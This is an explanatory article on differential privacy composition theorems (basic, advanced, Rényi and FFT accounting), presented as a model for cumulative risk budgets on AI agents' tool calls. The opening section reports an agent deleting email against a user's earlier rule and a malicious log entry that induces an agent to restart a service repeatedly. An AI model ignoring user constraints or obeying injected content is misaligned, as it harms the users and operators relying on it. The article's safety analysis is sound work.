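# Differential privacy composition theorems as a model for cumulative risk budgets

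## Accumulating risk and what differential privacy measures

A cumulative risk budget is a limit, set in advance, on the total risk of a series of operations. Each operation uses up part of it. The most developed example comes from differential privacy, a mathematical definition of privacy for statistics about people. Its composition theorems bound the total privacy loss from many operations on the same data, given a bound on the loss from each one. Researchers have also proposed similar budgets for AI agents, mostly since 2025. These agents are systems in which a language model acts through software tools such as an email account, a file system or a payment service.

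### Small risks over many actions

Developers often place a gate between an AI agent and its tools, which is a check that allows or refuses each action the agent proposes. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that estimates the probability that each proposed tool call is wrong, then runs the call directly, verifies it first, tries it in a sandbox or sends it to a person for approval. Letting a low-risk action through is sensible when that action is considered alone, but small risks accumulate over many actions.

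Suppose that every approved action fails with probability p, and that the failures are independent. All N actions succeed with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 5% and N = 14, (0.95)^14 is about 0.49, so the chance of at least one failure is about 51%. A stricter gate delays the problem but doesn't remove it. The chance passes one half at the 69th action when p = 1%, and at the 693rd when p = 0.1%. Agents that work for a long time can take that many actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), an account of the company's internal use of a long-running model, draws the lesson that persistence helps a model solve hard problems but also gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

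Independence is a strong assumption. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on safety in multi-turn interactions, instead uses the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one failure never exceeds the sum of the individual chances. For fourteen actions at 5% each, the chance is therefore at most 70%, however the failures depend on one another. If all fourteen actions share a single hidden flaw, so that either all of them fail or none does, the chance is only 5%. Knowing only the risk of each action therefore leaves the overall risk anywhere between 5% and 70%.

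*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which the risk does grow. If, after every history without a violation, the next step has at least a probability p of causing one, then the probability of a violation within n steps is at least 1 − (1 − p)^n, whether or not the steps are independent. This result doesn't apply to the shared-flaw case, because a safe first action there shows that the remaining thirteen are safe too. It also doesn't apply to a hazard that fades fast enough. If the probability starts at 5% and halves at each step, the union bound keeps the total below 10% however many steps there are.

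Their experiment suggests that the hazard per task can be substantial. For example, a user tells an agent to ask before deleting any email, and much later asks it to resume cleaning the inbox. In 11.5% of matched cases, OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 completed the task safely when the current request restated the rule, but broke the rule when it appeared only earlier in the conversation. This rate is for one resumed task, and the proof shows that the risk grows over many tasks if the hazard persists.

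Some harm does not fit the formula, because no single action fails. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a malicious log entry that repeatedly induces an agent to restart a service it has permission to restart. Each restart satisfies the rules, but the service stays down. OpenAI concluded from its own incidents that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved.

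### How accurate answers give a data set away

Privacy researchers faced this problem well before AI agents became a concern. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, show that answering only questions about large groups does little to protect individuals. If a hospital follows this rule, an analyst who knows that Mr X is in its database can ask how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. Both questions concern large groups, but the difference between the two answers reveals whether Mr X has the trait.

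Dwork and Roth give two reasons why it doesn't work to check each question against earlier ones and refuse any that would complete such a pair. A refusal can itself reveal the secret. The check can also be too hard to compute, and if the query language is rich enough, there may be no algorithm that decides whether two questions form an attack.

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed in 2003 that adding a little error to the answers does not help much either. Their data set holds one secret bit per person, and each query counts the people in a chosen group whose bit is 1. The curator, who holds the data, gives answers that are off by at most E. An attacker with an answer for every possible group searches for any data set whose counts are all within E of those answers.

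Such a candidate is wrong about at most 4E people. Among the people whose true bit is 1 and whose candidate bit is 0, the true count is the size of the group and the candidate count is zero. Both counts lie within E of the same published answer, so the group has at most 2E members. The same argument limits the group whose true bit is 0 and whose candidate bit is 1 to 2E members. With 1,000 people and answers off by up to 10, the attacker recovers at least 960 of the secret bits.

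Nobody can ask about every possible group in a data set of realistic size, but Dinur and Nissim also gave an efficient attack that needs far fewer queries and works when the errors are well below the square root of the number of people. Dwork and Roth call the general lesson the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery: "overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy in a spectacular way". According to *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, an explanatory article, the discovery led directly to the definition of differential privacy.

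### The definition

A mechanism is a randomised procedure that takes a data set and releases an output, such as a count or a table. Two data sets are neighbouring if they are identical except that one contains one more person's record. Differential privacy measures how differently a mechanism behaves on neighbouring data sets.

The randomness is essential. Suppose a mechanism uses no randomness and gives different outputs on some two data sets. If we change the first data set into the second one record at a time, the output must change at some step. The data sets just before and after that step differ in a single record but give different outputs, so an observer who knows all the other records can use the output to tell the two apart.

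For neighbouring data sets x and y, a mechanism M and an output o, the privacy loss is

L(o) = ln( Pr[M(x) = o] / Pr[M(y) = o] ).

Privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability with one person's data and its probability without that data. A loss of zero means the output is no evidence of whether the data was included, and a negative loss means the output is more likely without the data. The ratios from separate operations multiply, so their logarithms add.

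A mechanism is ε-differentially private if its privacy loss is at most ε (epsilon) for every output and every pair of neighbouring datasets, taken in either order. At ε = 0.1, an output can be at most about 10.5% more likely with a person's data than without it. At ε = 1, it can be up to about 2.7 times as likely, and at ε = 5 up to about 148 times, which is a very weak guarantee.

Many useful mechanisms cannot meet a bound that holds for every output without exception. The wider definition, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, requires for every set S of outputs and all neighbours x and y that

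Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ.

Delta (δ) is an allowance for failure of the ε bound, and it must be very small. A mechanism that publishes each person's complete record with probability one in a million satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = one in a million. On a database of a million people, it exposes an average of one complete record per run. Dwork and Roth therefore warn against values of δ near one divided by the number of records.

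### Two mechanisms

Randomised response is older than the definition of differential privacy. The course slides *Lecture 2* credit it to Warner (1965), and social scientists have used it to ask about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. Each respondent flips a coin in private. If it lands tails, she answers truthfully. If it lands heads, she flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, so her answer is true 75% of the time.

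For a single respondent, differential privacy compares the data set in which her true answer is "yes" with the one in which it is "no". She says "yes" with probability 3/4 in the first case and 1/4 in the second, a ratio of 3. The ratio for "no" is also 3, with the cases exchanged, so the mechanism is ε-differentially private with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. The value of ε depends on the bias of the coin. If the coin led to truthful answers 90% of the time, ε would be ln 9, or about 2.2, and at 55% it would be about 0.2.

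The survey can still estimate how common the property is. If a fraction q of the respondents have it, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + q/2. A result of 40% "yes" answers therefore suggests a true share of about 30%, though no single answer proves that the respondent has the property.

δ depends on how far the probabilities overshoot the bound as well as how often, so it can be much smaller than the probability that the loss exceeds ε. People often describe it as that probability, and Dwork and Roth gloss it in nearly those words. If the loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ, the inequality above holds, but the converse can fail, as the same example shows. With ε = 1, slightly below ln 3, randomised response satisfies the definition with δ of about 0.07, since 3/4 exceeds e × 1/4 by that much. Yet the loss is 1.1, and so above ε, in 75% of runs.

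The Laplace mechanism answers a numerical query f by computing the true answer and adding random noise. The amount of noise depends on the query's sensitivity, written Δf, which is the largest change that one person's record can make to the true answer. The noise is drawn from the Laplace distribution with scale b = Δf/ε, whose density at a value z is (1/2b)·exp(−|z|/b). This density has a sharp peak at zero and falls exponentially on both sides. Changing one person's record shifts the peak by at most Δf, which changes the density at any point by a factor of at most exp(Δf/b) = e^ε, as ε-differential privacy requires.

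For a count, one person changes the answer by at most 1, so the noise has scale 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the average error is 10, and the error exceeds 30 about 5% of the time. The error is the same for a thousand people as for a hundred million, so the relative error is very small in large data sets. In the hospital example, the noise makes it hard to detect Mr X's contribution of 0 or 1 in the difference between the two counts. The noise needed grows with the number of questions. Dwork and Roth note that one person might change every answer in an arbitrary list of m counts, so keeping the same ε for the whole list requires noise of scale m/ε on each answer.

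### What an observer can do with the output

Anyone can analyse a published output without weakening its differential privacy guarantee, as long as the analysis does not go back to the private data. This property is called immunity to post-processing. To prove it, let g be any function of the output, let S be any set of results, and let T be the set of outputs that g sends into S. Then g(M(x)) is in S exactly when M(x) is in T, and the definition's bound applies to every set of outputs, including T. If g uses its own randomness, it is equivalent to a random choice among fixed functions, and the bound still holds after averaging over them.

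Outside knowledge is harder to protect against, and older methods failed to do so. Researchers identified Netflix customers in "anonymised" viewing histories by matching them with public entries in the Internet Movie Database. A curator cannot list in advance every other source an attacker might have. Differential privacy does not require such a list, because its bound concerns only the mechanism's random choices and holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets. The bound therefore applies even when an observer already knows every record but one.

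By Bayes' rule, an observer's odds after seeing an output equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is at most e^ε. Someone who thinks it 10% likely that a respondent has broken the law, and then hears her randomised "yes", should raise his estimate to 25%. If gossip or another database had made him more suspicious to begin with, his final estimate would be higher, but her answer would still multiply his odds by 3.

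The bound limits only the difference that one person's data makes. Dwork and Roth give the example of a smoker whose insurance premium rises after a study shows that smoking causes cancer. The study harmed him, but it would have done so whether or not he took part. Under the bound, if his chance of losing his insurance were 2% without his record in the study, it would be at most about 2.2% with it at ε = 0.1.

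### Budgets

Risk accumulates over many releases even when each one carries a guarantee of this kind. If a respondent answers the same sensitive question ten times with fresh coins and says "yes" every time, each answer satisfies the same bound, but the combined ratio is 3^10, or about 59,000 to 1, which leaves her almost no deniability.

A budget is a cap on the total. In differential privacy, the curator fixes a total ε, and usually a total δ, for everything that anyone will ever release from the data set. Each operation uses part of that total, and the curator stops answering before exceeding it. The charge for an operation, or for an approved action of an AI system, is the amount by which it reduces the remaining budget, and the ledger is the record of all charges against one budget. Unlike the hospital's auditor, the curator does not have to recognise an attack, because the account depends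 only on the bounds that the mechanisms guarantee and on a theorem for adding them up.

AI agents already raise this question for privacy itself. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in language-model agents, points out that an agent can issue many queries in one session, so the accounting must cover the whole session, and lists this as an open problem. The wider proposal is for a gate to track and cap, in the same way, the harm an AI system does, the resources it gathers or the influence it acquires. How much this would guarantee depends on which conditions of the composition theorems still hold when the capped quantity is not privacy loss.

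## Basic and advanced composition

A curator who caps the total privacy loss needs a rule for combining the bounds on single operations into a bound on the total. The simplest rule adds the ε values. A second rule, advanced composition, allows a slightly larger δ so that the total ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of operations.

### Adding the bounds

Suppose an analyst runs k mechanisms on the same data set, and the j-th mechanism is εⱼ-differentially private. Basic composition guarantees that the full list of outputs is ε-differentially private with ε = ε₁ + … + εₖ.

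The proof multiplies likelihood ratios. For a data set x, the probability of the outputs o₁, …, oₖ is a product of conditional probabilities:

Pr[o₁, …, oₖ | x] = Pr[o₁ | x] · Pr[o₂ | x, o₁] · … · Pr[oₖ | x, o₁, …, oₖ₋₁].

The probability for a neighbouring data set y has the same form. Dividing one product by the other gives a product of k ratios. The j-th ratio is at most e^εⱼ, so the combined ratio is at most e^(ε₁ + … + εₖ). For the respondent who says "yes" ten times, the combined ratio of 3^10 equals this bound.

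The proof also covers adaptive analysts, who choose each mechanism based on earlier outputs. Given the same earlier outputs, the analyst makes the same choice whether the data set is x or y, so the choice does not change the ratio. The proof requires only that the bound on the j-th ratio hold for every possible sequence of earlier outputs.

*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) describes composition as a game in which an adversary tries to work out a hidden bit. The bit determines whether the adversary's queries go to databases with a certain person's record or without it. In each of k rounds, the adversary uses everything seen so far to pick a pair of databases, a query and a mechanism. The adversary must not know the bit in advance, every mechanism must meet its privacy guarantee, and each round must use fresh randomness.

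Each release needs fresh randomness. Suppose the hospital adds Laplace noise to its two counts of the sickle cell trait, with and without Mr X. If it uses the same random draw for both, each count alone is still ε-differentially private, but an analyst who subtracts one from the other cancels the noise and learns exactly whether Mr X has the trait.

Some mechanisms answer a series of queries, so an adversary could query several of them at once and use one's answers to choose what to ask another. *Composition Theorems for Interactive Differential Privacy* (Lyu, 2022) proves that the bounds for running the mechanisms one after another still hold in this case, as long as the mechanisms run independently. Therefore, even if analysts with separate privacy quotas coordinate their queries, they can't extract more than the composition of their quotas allows.

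The δ values also add. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) shows that, on any two neighbouring data sets, an (ε, δ)-differentially private mechanism is equivalent to a random choice between two branches. With probability 1 − δ it takes a good branch, where the loss never exceeds ε. With probability δ it takes a bad branch, where anything can happen, including publishing the data. For example, randomised response with fair coins is equivalent, at ε = 1, to a survey that records the truth with probability 7% and otherwise flips a biased coin that favours the truth by e to 1 instead of 3 to 1.

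By the union bound, the chance that any of the k operations takes its bad branch is at most δ₁ + … + δₖ. If none does, the ε values add as before. A thousand operations, each with a δ of one in a billion, therefore have a total δ of one in a million.

No rule can improve on adding the ε values if the ε bound must hold for every output. Steinke's example is a list of k counts with Laplace noise, where one person's record raises every count by 1. If all k noise draws are positive, each answer's privacy loss takes its largest value, and the total loss equals the sum of the ε values. This has probability 2^−k, or about one in 10^30 for 100 counts. A curator who accepts a tiny δ can ignore such an event and get a better bound.

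### Advanced composition

Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved the advanced composition theorem in 2010. In the form that Kairouz and colleagues give, it covers k adaptively chosen mechanisms, each of them (ε, δ)-differentially private. For any δ′ above zero, the combination is (ε_total, kδ + δ′)-differentially private, where

ε_total = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

The first term grows with the square root of k. The second grows linearly with k, but for small ε it is about kε², far less than the kε that basic composition gives.

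Randomised response shows why advanced composition can give a smaller bound than basic composition. At ε = 0.1, a respondent's answer is true with probability 52.5%. A true answer has a privacy loss of 0.1 and a false one has a loss of −0.1, so the average loss is only 0.005. After 100 independently randomised answers, the total loss averages about 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 1. Basic composition gives a bound of 10, but the total reaches 10 only if all 100 answers are true, which has a probability of about 10^−28.

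The proof extends this reasoning to all mechanisms and to adaptive choice. It starts with mechanisms whose δ is zero.

Each privacy loss lies between −ε and ε, whatever the earlier outputs were, because the definition of differential privacy applies to neighbouring data sets in either order.

**The mean loss of each operation is small.** Given the history, let P(o) and Q(o) be the probabilities of the next output o under x and y. The mean loss under x is the sum of P·ln(P/Q) over all outputs. The sum of Q·ln(Q/P) is never negative, so adding it gives an upper bound on the mean, which is the sum of (P − Q)·ln(P/Q). The logarithm is at most ε in size, and P and Q differ by at most (e^ε − 1) times the smaller of the two. The mean is therefore at most ε(e^ε − 1), or about ε² for small ε. Over k operations, the means add up to at most the second term of the theorem.

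The mean privacy loss cannot be close to ε. If the loss were ε on every output, each output would be e^ε times as likely under x as under y, and the probabilities under x would add up to more than 1. Steinke uses this constraint to prove a sharper bound of ε²/2 on the mean.

**Large deviations are rare.** Subtract from each loss its mean given the history. The running sum of the remainders is a martingale, which is a process whose next step averages zero whatever has happened so far. The remainders need not be independent, which is why the argument survives adaptive choice. Each one stays within a range of width 2ε, and the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality then bounds the chance that their sum reaches a value t:

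Pr[sum ≥ t] ≤ exp(−t² / (2kε²)).

To prove the inequality, take any positive number s. For every history, the average of exp(s × remainder) is at most exp(s²ε²/2). Multiplying the k bounds shows that the average of exp(s × sum) is at most exp(ks²ε²/2). Markov's inequality then bounds the probability by exp(ks²ε²/2 − st), which is smallest when s = t/(kε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ′ gives t = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)), the first term of the theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ′, the total loss is below t plus the sum of the means. This bound fails with probability at most δ′, so the composition is (ε_total, δ′)-differentially private. If the mechanisms have a positive δ, the same argument applies when all of them take their good branches, and the union bound adds kδ to δ′.

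The square root therefore depends on the gap between the maximum loss, ε, and the mean loss, which is at most about ε². Harm may not have a similar gap between its maximum and its mean.

### When the square root helps

The table applies the theorem with δ′ = 10⁻⁶ to mechanisms whose own δ is zero.

| Operations (k) | ε of each | Sum of the ε values | Deviation term | Mean term | Advanced total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
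| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 1.66 | 0.10 | 1.76 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 5.26 | 1.05 | 6.31 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.66 | 0.11 | 1.77 |

The first two rows have the same sum, but advanced composition lowers the bound much more in the first, where many small losses have more chance to cancel. In the third row, it gives a worse bound than simple addition. With δ′ at one in a million, the deviation term is about 5.26 × ε√k, which is larger than kε until k reaches 28. With the mean term included, advanced composition at ε = 0.1 gives the smaller total only from the 35th operation on.

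If ε is ln 2 (about 0.69) or more, the mean term alone is at least as large as the sum from basic composition, so the 2010 formula never gives a smaller bound. Randomised response with fair coins has an ε of about 1.1, which is in this range. Both bounds are valid, so a curator can compute both and use the smaller.

When a budget fixes the total ε, the composition rule determines how many operations fit under it. With a total of 1 and a charge of 0.01 per operation, addition allows 100 operations and advanced composition allows 337. With a charge of 0.001, addition allows 1,000 and advanced composition about 34,000. Making each charge ten times smaller therefore allows about a hundred times as many operations under advanced composition, compared with ten times as many under addition.

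The total ε grows roughly with the square root of k while the deviation term is larger than the mean term. At ε = 0.1 per operation, the mean term overtakes the deviation term after about 2,500 operations, and from then on the total grows nearly in proportion to k. By then the total ε is above 50, too large to be a useful guarantee, so the square root is a fair description within any reasonable budget.

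Operations often have different ε values. Steinke proves a version of the theorem for this case, with the sharper bound on the mean:

ε_total = ½(ε₁² + … + εₖ²) + √(2 ln(1/δ′) · (ε₁² + … + εₖ²)).

Here the total depends on the sum of the squared ε values, so a single large value can remove the benefit. For 99 operations at ε = 0.01 and one at ε = 1, the sum is 1.99, but the formula gives about 5.8, nearly all of it from the one large operation.

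Advanced composition requires analysts to fix the ε values before the first operation. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2023) points out that analysts can still choose the mechanisms as they go, but that choosing the privacy parameters this way requires a privacy filter.

### Why the square root cannot be avoided

Advanced composition also reduces the noise that a curator must add. Suppose she wants to publish 1,000 counts with a total ε of 1, and one person might affect them all. Under basic composition, each count needs Laplace noise of scale 1,000, so the average error is also 1,000. If she allows a total δ of one in a million, Steinke's version of advanced composition reduces the scale to about 169.

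Could a cleverer mechanism avoid the growth altogether? Steinke proves that it could not. He considers n people with k yes-or-no attributes each, and a mechanism that publishes the share of people who have each attribute. If δ is at most 1/(100n) and k is at least 200(e^ε − 1)²n, there is some data set on which the typical error (the root mean square over the attributes) is at least

√k / (16n(e^ε − 1)),

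or 1/10 if that is smaller. With 100 people, 60,000 attributes and ε = 1, the shares must be off by about 9 percentage points.

The proof uses randomly drawn data and measures how strongly the published shares correlate with the records used to compute them. Accurate shares must correlate with those records because they reflect the random features of the sample. Under differential privacy, however, replacing one person's record hardly changes the distribution of the output, so each record can correlate with the output only slightly more than the record of someone who was not in the data. Adding these small correlations over n people gives an upper limit on the total correlation, which an output with too little error would exceed. Attackers can use the same correlation to find out whether someone was in a data set, in what researchers call a tracing attack.

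This argument fixes the rate of growth, but it leaves open how far a curator could improve the constants in the advanced composition formula.

### The exact optimum

Kairouz and colleagues found the best possible bound for k mechanisms that share the same ε and δ. They show that randomised response is the worst case. Take any ε-differentially private mechanism, and let P and Q be its output distributions on two neighbouring data sets. Define

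A = (e^ε P − Q) / (e^ε − 1) and B = (e^ε Q − P) / (e^ε − 1).

A and B are both probability distributions because P and Q are always within a factor of e^ε of each other. Randomised response can report which data set is in use, giving the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The final output is then drawn from A if the answer names the first data set and from B if it names the second. This procedure reproduces P and Q exactly, so every such mechanism is randomised response followed by post-processing, which cannot weaken the guarantee.

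For k rounds of randomised response, the calculation is simple. If ℓ of the answers are false, the total loss is (k − 2ℓ)ε, and ℓ follows a binomial distribution. When the mechanisms' own δ is zero, the smallest δ that goes with a total of ε_total is

Σ Pr[ℓ false answers] · (1 − e^(ε_total − (k − 2ℓ)ε)),

where the sum covers only those ℓ for which the loss exceeds ε_total.

With a total δ of one in a million, the exact optimal ε is about 1.4 in the table's first case and 4.8 in its second, both just under 25% lower than the advanced composition totals. In the third case it is 0.9994, so adding the ε values is nearly optimal. A bound well below 1 would have to ignore the event that all ten answers are true, which has a probability of about 0.16%, far more than the δ allows.

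*The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (Murtagh and Vadhan, 2015) reports savings of 30–40% from using the exact bound in its own numerical comparisons. The paper also extends this bound to mechanisms with different ε values. The total loss then depends on which answers are false as well as how many, so the formula has a term for every subset of the operations, or about 10^30 terms for 100 operations.

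Murtagh and Vadhan prove that computing the optimal composition bound exactly is #P-complete. A fast algorithm for it would also give a fast way to count the solutions of any logical formula, so such an algorithm almost certainly does not exist. The problem stays this hard even if every δ is zero and the ε values add up to less than any chosen positive constant.

The difficulty matters little in practice, because the same paper gives an algorithm that approximates the optimum as closely as a curator likes. Its running time grows only polynomially with the number of operations and the accuracy required. Murtagh and Vadhan built the algorithm into a tool for researchers who share sensitive data sets. Users choose which statistics to release, see how accurate each would be, and move privacy budget between them. Many other curators use Rényi divergences, which summarise the whole distribution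 of the loss and are easy to add.

### Disjoint data

The bounds so far assume that one person's record can affect every operation. In parallel composition, each operation uses a separate group of people, so the total privacy loss is much smaller.

Suppose a hospital network assigns each patient to a region based only on that patient's record, then runs one mechanism on each region's records. Adding one patient changes the input to only one mechanism. In the product of likelihood ratios, the ratio for every other region is exactly 1, so the combined ratio is at most e^εⱼ, where j is the patient's region. To cover every patient, the guarantee for the whole release must use the largest regional ε. Fifty regional counts, each with ε = 0.1, have a total ε of 0.1, whereas basic composition would give 5. The overall δ is likewise the largest regional δ.

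The bound depends on how neighbouring data sets are defined. Some researchers, including Murtagh and Vadhan, call two data sets neighbouring if they have the same size and differ in one record. Under this definition, changing a record can move a patient from one region to another and so affect two groups. The bound is then the sum of the two largest ε values, or 0.2 in the example.

The groups must also be disjoint. If a patient can appear in the records of up to three regions, three of the ratios can differ from 1, and their ε values add. A curator who runs several operations on each group first combines the ε values within each group, then takes the largest total. A hospital that publishes one count a year at ε = 0.1 for ten years uses a total ε of 1 by basic composition if the same patients return every year, but 0.1 if each year's patients are new.

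## Rényi accounting and the distribution of loss

Basic and advanced composition use only one pair (ε, δ) for each operation. Privacy loss is a random variable, and mechanisms with the same pair can have very different loss distributions. Rényi accounting keeps more information about each distribution, which often gives a much smaller bound on the total loss.

### What a single pair leaves out

The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the true answer. If one person's record changes that answer by 1, the privacy loss is also normally distributed, with mean 1/(2σ²) and standard deviation 1/σ. At σ = 100, the mean loss is 0.00005 and the standard deviation is 0.01.

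A normal distribution has no maximum, so the Gaussian mechanism is not ε-differentially private for any ε. Instead it satisfies a curve of (ε, δ) pairs. At σ = 100, these include ε = 0.03 with a δ of about four in a million, and ε = 0.05 with a δ of about one in two billion. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, points out that choosing a single point on this curve leaves out important information about the mechanism.

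A single (ε, δ) pair doesn't show how large the privacy loss can be when it exceeds ε. A composition theorem that uses only this pair therefore has to allow for complete exposure with probability δ at every operation, even though Gaussian noise never exposes a record completely.

Suppose a curator makes 1,000 Gaussian releases at σ = 100 and allows a total δ of one in a million, split equally between the releases and the advanced composition theorem. The standard formula, ε = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/σ, gives each release an ε of about 0.066, and advanced composition then gives a total of about 15.7. Using the smallest valid ε for each release, about 0.050, reduces this total to about 11, but the true total is below 1.4.

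### Rényi divergence

Let P and Q be a mechanism's output distributions on two neighbouring data sets, and let L be the privacy loss. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

D_α(P‖Q) = ln( E[e^((α − 1)L)] ) / (α − 1),

where E is the average over outputs drawn from P. The exponential gives large losses extra weight, and a higher order gives them more. As α approaches 1, the divergence approaches the mean loss. As α grows without limit, it approaches the maximum loss. For randomised response at ε = 0.1, the divergence rises from 0.005 near order 1 to about 0.044 at order 10, and it approaches 0.1 at very high orders.

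A mechanism satisfies Rényi differential privacy of order α with bound ε_α if, for every pair of neighbouring data sets, the Rényi divergence D_α between its output distributions is at most ε_α in both directions. The curator can record this bound at many orders to form what Mironov calls a budget curve.

A mechanism that satisfies any finite Rényi bound cannot publish a person's record, however rarely. If it did, some of its outputs would be impossible without that person's data. The privacy loss at those outputs would be infinite, and so would the Rényi divergence at every order above 1.

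### Adding the bounds and converting the total

Rényi bounds of the same order add. If two operations have bounds a and b at order α, their combined bound is a + b, even if the analyst chooses the second operation after seeing the first output. If their losses are L₁ and L₂, then e^((α − 1)(L₁ + L₂)) is the product of e^((α − 1)L₁) and e^((α − 1)L₂). For any given first output, the first factor is fixed and the second averages at most e^((α − 1)b). Since the first factor averages at most e^((α − 1)a), the product averages at most e^((α − 1)(a + b)).

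Most curators still want a final ε and δ. If the total at order α is ε_α, then e^((α − 1)L) averages at most e^((α − 1)ε_α), and Markov's inequality gives

Pr[L > ε] ≤ e^((α − 1)(ε_α − ε)).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives the conversion

ε = ε_α + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1).

The conversion holds at every order, so the curator can compute it at many orders and keep the smallest result. The second term is large at low orders, because a low moment only weakly limits the probability of rare large losses. The first term is the divergence, which rises with the order towards the maximum loss. The best order is higher when δ is smaller.

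### A thousand Gaussian releases

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and a query with sensitivity Δ, the Rényi divergence of order α is exactly αΔ²/(2σ²), so the budget curve is a straight line. Bun and Steinke (2016) build a definition around this case in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*. A mechanism satisfies ρ-zero-concentrated differential privacy if its Rényi divergence is at most ρα at every order α above 1. The single parameter ρ therefore bounds the whole curve, and the ρ values of successive operations add.

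With sensitivity 1 and σ = 100, each release has ρ = 1/20,000, or 0.00005, and 1,000 releases have a total ρ of 0.05. At δ = 10⁻⁶, ln(1/δ) is about 13.8, so the conversion gives

ε = 0.05α + 13.8/(α − 1).

The value of ε is about 13.9 at order 2, 3.7 at order 5 and 5.1 at order 100. Its minimum is about 1.71, at an order of about 17.6. Bun and Steinke's general formula, ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), gives the minimum without searching over orders.

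Part of the remaining error comes from the conversion. *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Renyi Differential Privacy* (2019) proves a tighter conversion, which reduces the total ε to about 1.47. For Gaussian noise, ε can also be computed exactly, because 1,000 releases at σ = 100 reveal as much as one release at σ = 100/√1,000, or about 3.16. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) gives Balle and Wang's exact formula for δ, which yields an ε of about 1.37.

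| Method | Information kept about each release | Total ε |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced composition, standard formula | One pair (ε, δ) | 15.7 |
| Advanced composition, smallest valid ε | One pair (ε, δ) | 11.1 |
| Rényi accounting, Mironov's conversion | Budget curve | 1.71 |
| Rényi accounting, tighter conversion | Budget curve | 1.47 |
| Exact calculation | Whole loss distribution | 1.37 |

Rényi accounting improves most on advanced composition when a single (ε, δ) pair describes the mechanism poorly, as with Gaussian noise. The improvement can be much smaller for other mechanisms. Bun and Steinke prove that any ε-differentially private mechanism has a ρ of at most ε²/2, so a thousand operations at ε = 0.01 have a total ρ of at most 0.05. This gives a total ε of at most 1.71, only slightly below the 1.76 from advanced composition.

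### The moments accountant

Researchers developed much of this method to train neural networks on private data. Each training step takes a batch of examples, computes a gradient for each example (the change to the network's parameters that would most quickly reduce its error on that example), and adjusts the parameters using the average. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) makes each step private by scaling down any gradient longer than a fixed limit, so that no example has too much influence, and then adding Gaussian noise in proportion to that limit. This is called differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD).

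Training can take thousands of steps, and random batches make each step more private. If a batch includes each example with probability 1%, a given person's data usually has no effect on the step. The privacy loss is small most of the time and occasionally much larger, so the budget curve is low at low orders and steep at high ones. A straight line fits this curve poorly, so accountants for DP-SGD track each order separately.

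Abadi and colleagues tracked privacy loss with a method they called the moments accountant. For each of a range of values of λ, it computes the logarithm of the average of e^(λL) at every step, where L is the privacy loss, and adds these logarithms across steps. It then uses Markov's inequality to convert the totals into an (ε, δ) guarantee. With λ = α − 1, each logarithm is λ times a Rényi divergence of order α, so Mironov's definition of Rényi differential privacy a year later made the quantity the accountant was already tracking a privacy guarantee. For the same training run of 10,000 steps with 1% batches, noise level σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the moments accountant gives an ε of about 1.26, while advanced composition gives about 9.34.

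### Computing the distribution directly

A numerical accountant avoids the conversion by computing the distribution of the total loss. It first places each operation's loss distribution on a grid of evenly spaced values, rounding so that the result can overstate the loss but not understate it. The distribution of a sum of independent losses is the convolution of their separate distributions, which the fast Fourier transform computes quickly. The accountant then reads off δ for any chosen ε from

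δ = Σ Pr[total loss = ℓ] · (1 − e^(ε − ℓ)),

where the sum covers every ℓ above ε. The exact optimum for randomised response is this sum with a binomial distribution.

The calculation needs a loss distribution that covers every pair of neighbouring data sets. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) explains that accountants use a dominating pair for this: two distributions at least as easy to tell apart as the mechanism's outputs on any neighbouring data sets. The analyst must fix each operation's loss distribution in advance, as with the ε values in advanced composition. Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* that the total can otherwise exceed the budget.

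Researchers built the first numerical accountants in 2018 and 2019. *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT* (2019) applied the fast Fourier transform to this accounting. *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (Koskela and Honkela, 2021) extended the method to sequences of different mechanisms and bounded its numerical error.

By 2026, tracking the full distribution of privacy loss was the usual way to account for DP-SGD. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (Feldman and Shenfeld, 2026) calls it the standard approach and lists several software libraries that support it. Rényi accounting remains in use, especially where the full distribution is hard to compute. For example, *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) develops new Rényi accountants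 for training methods whose noise is correlated between steps.

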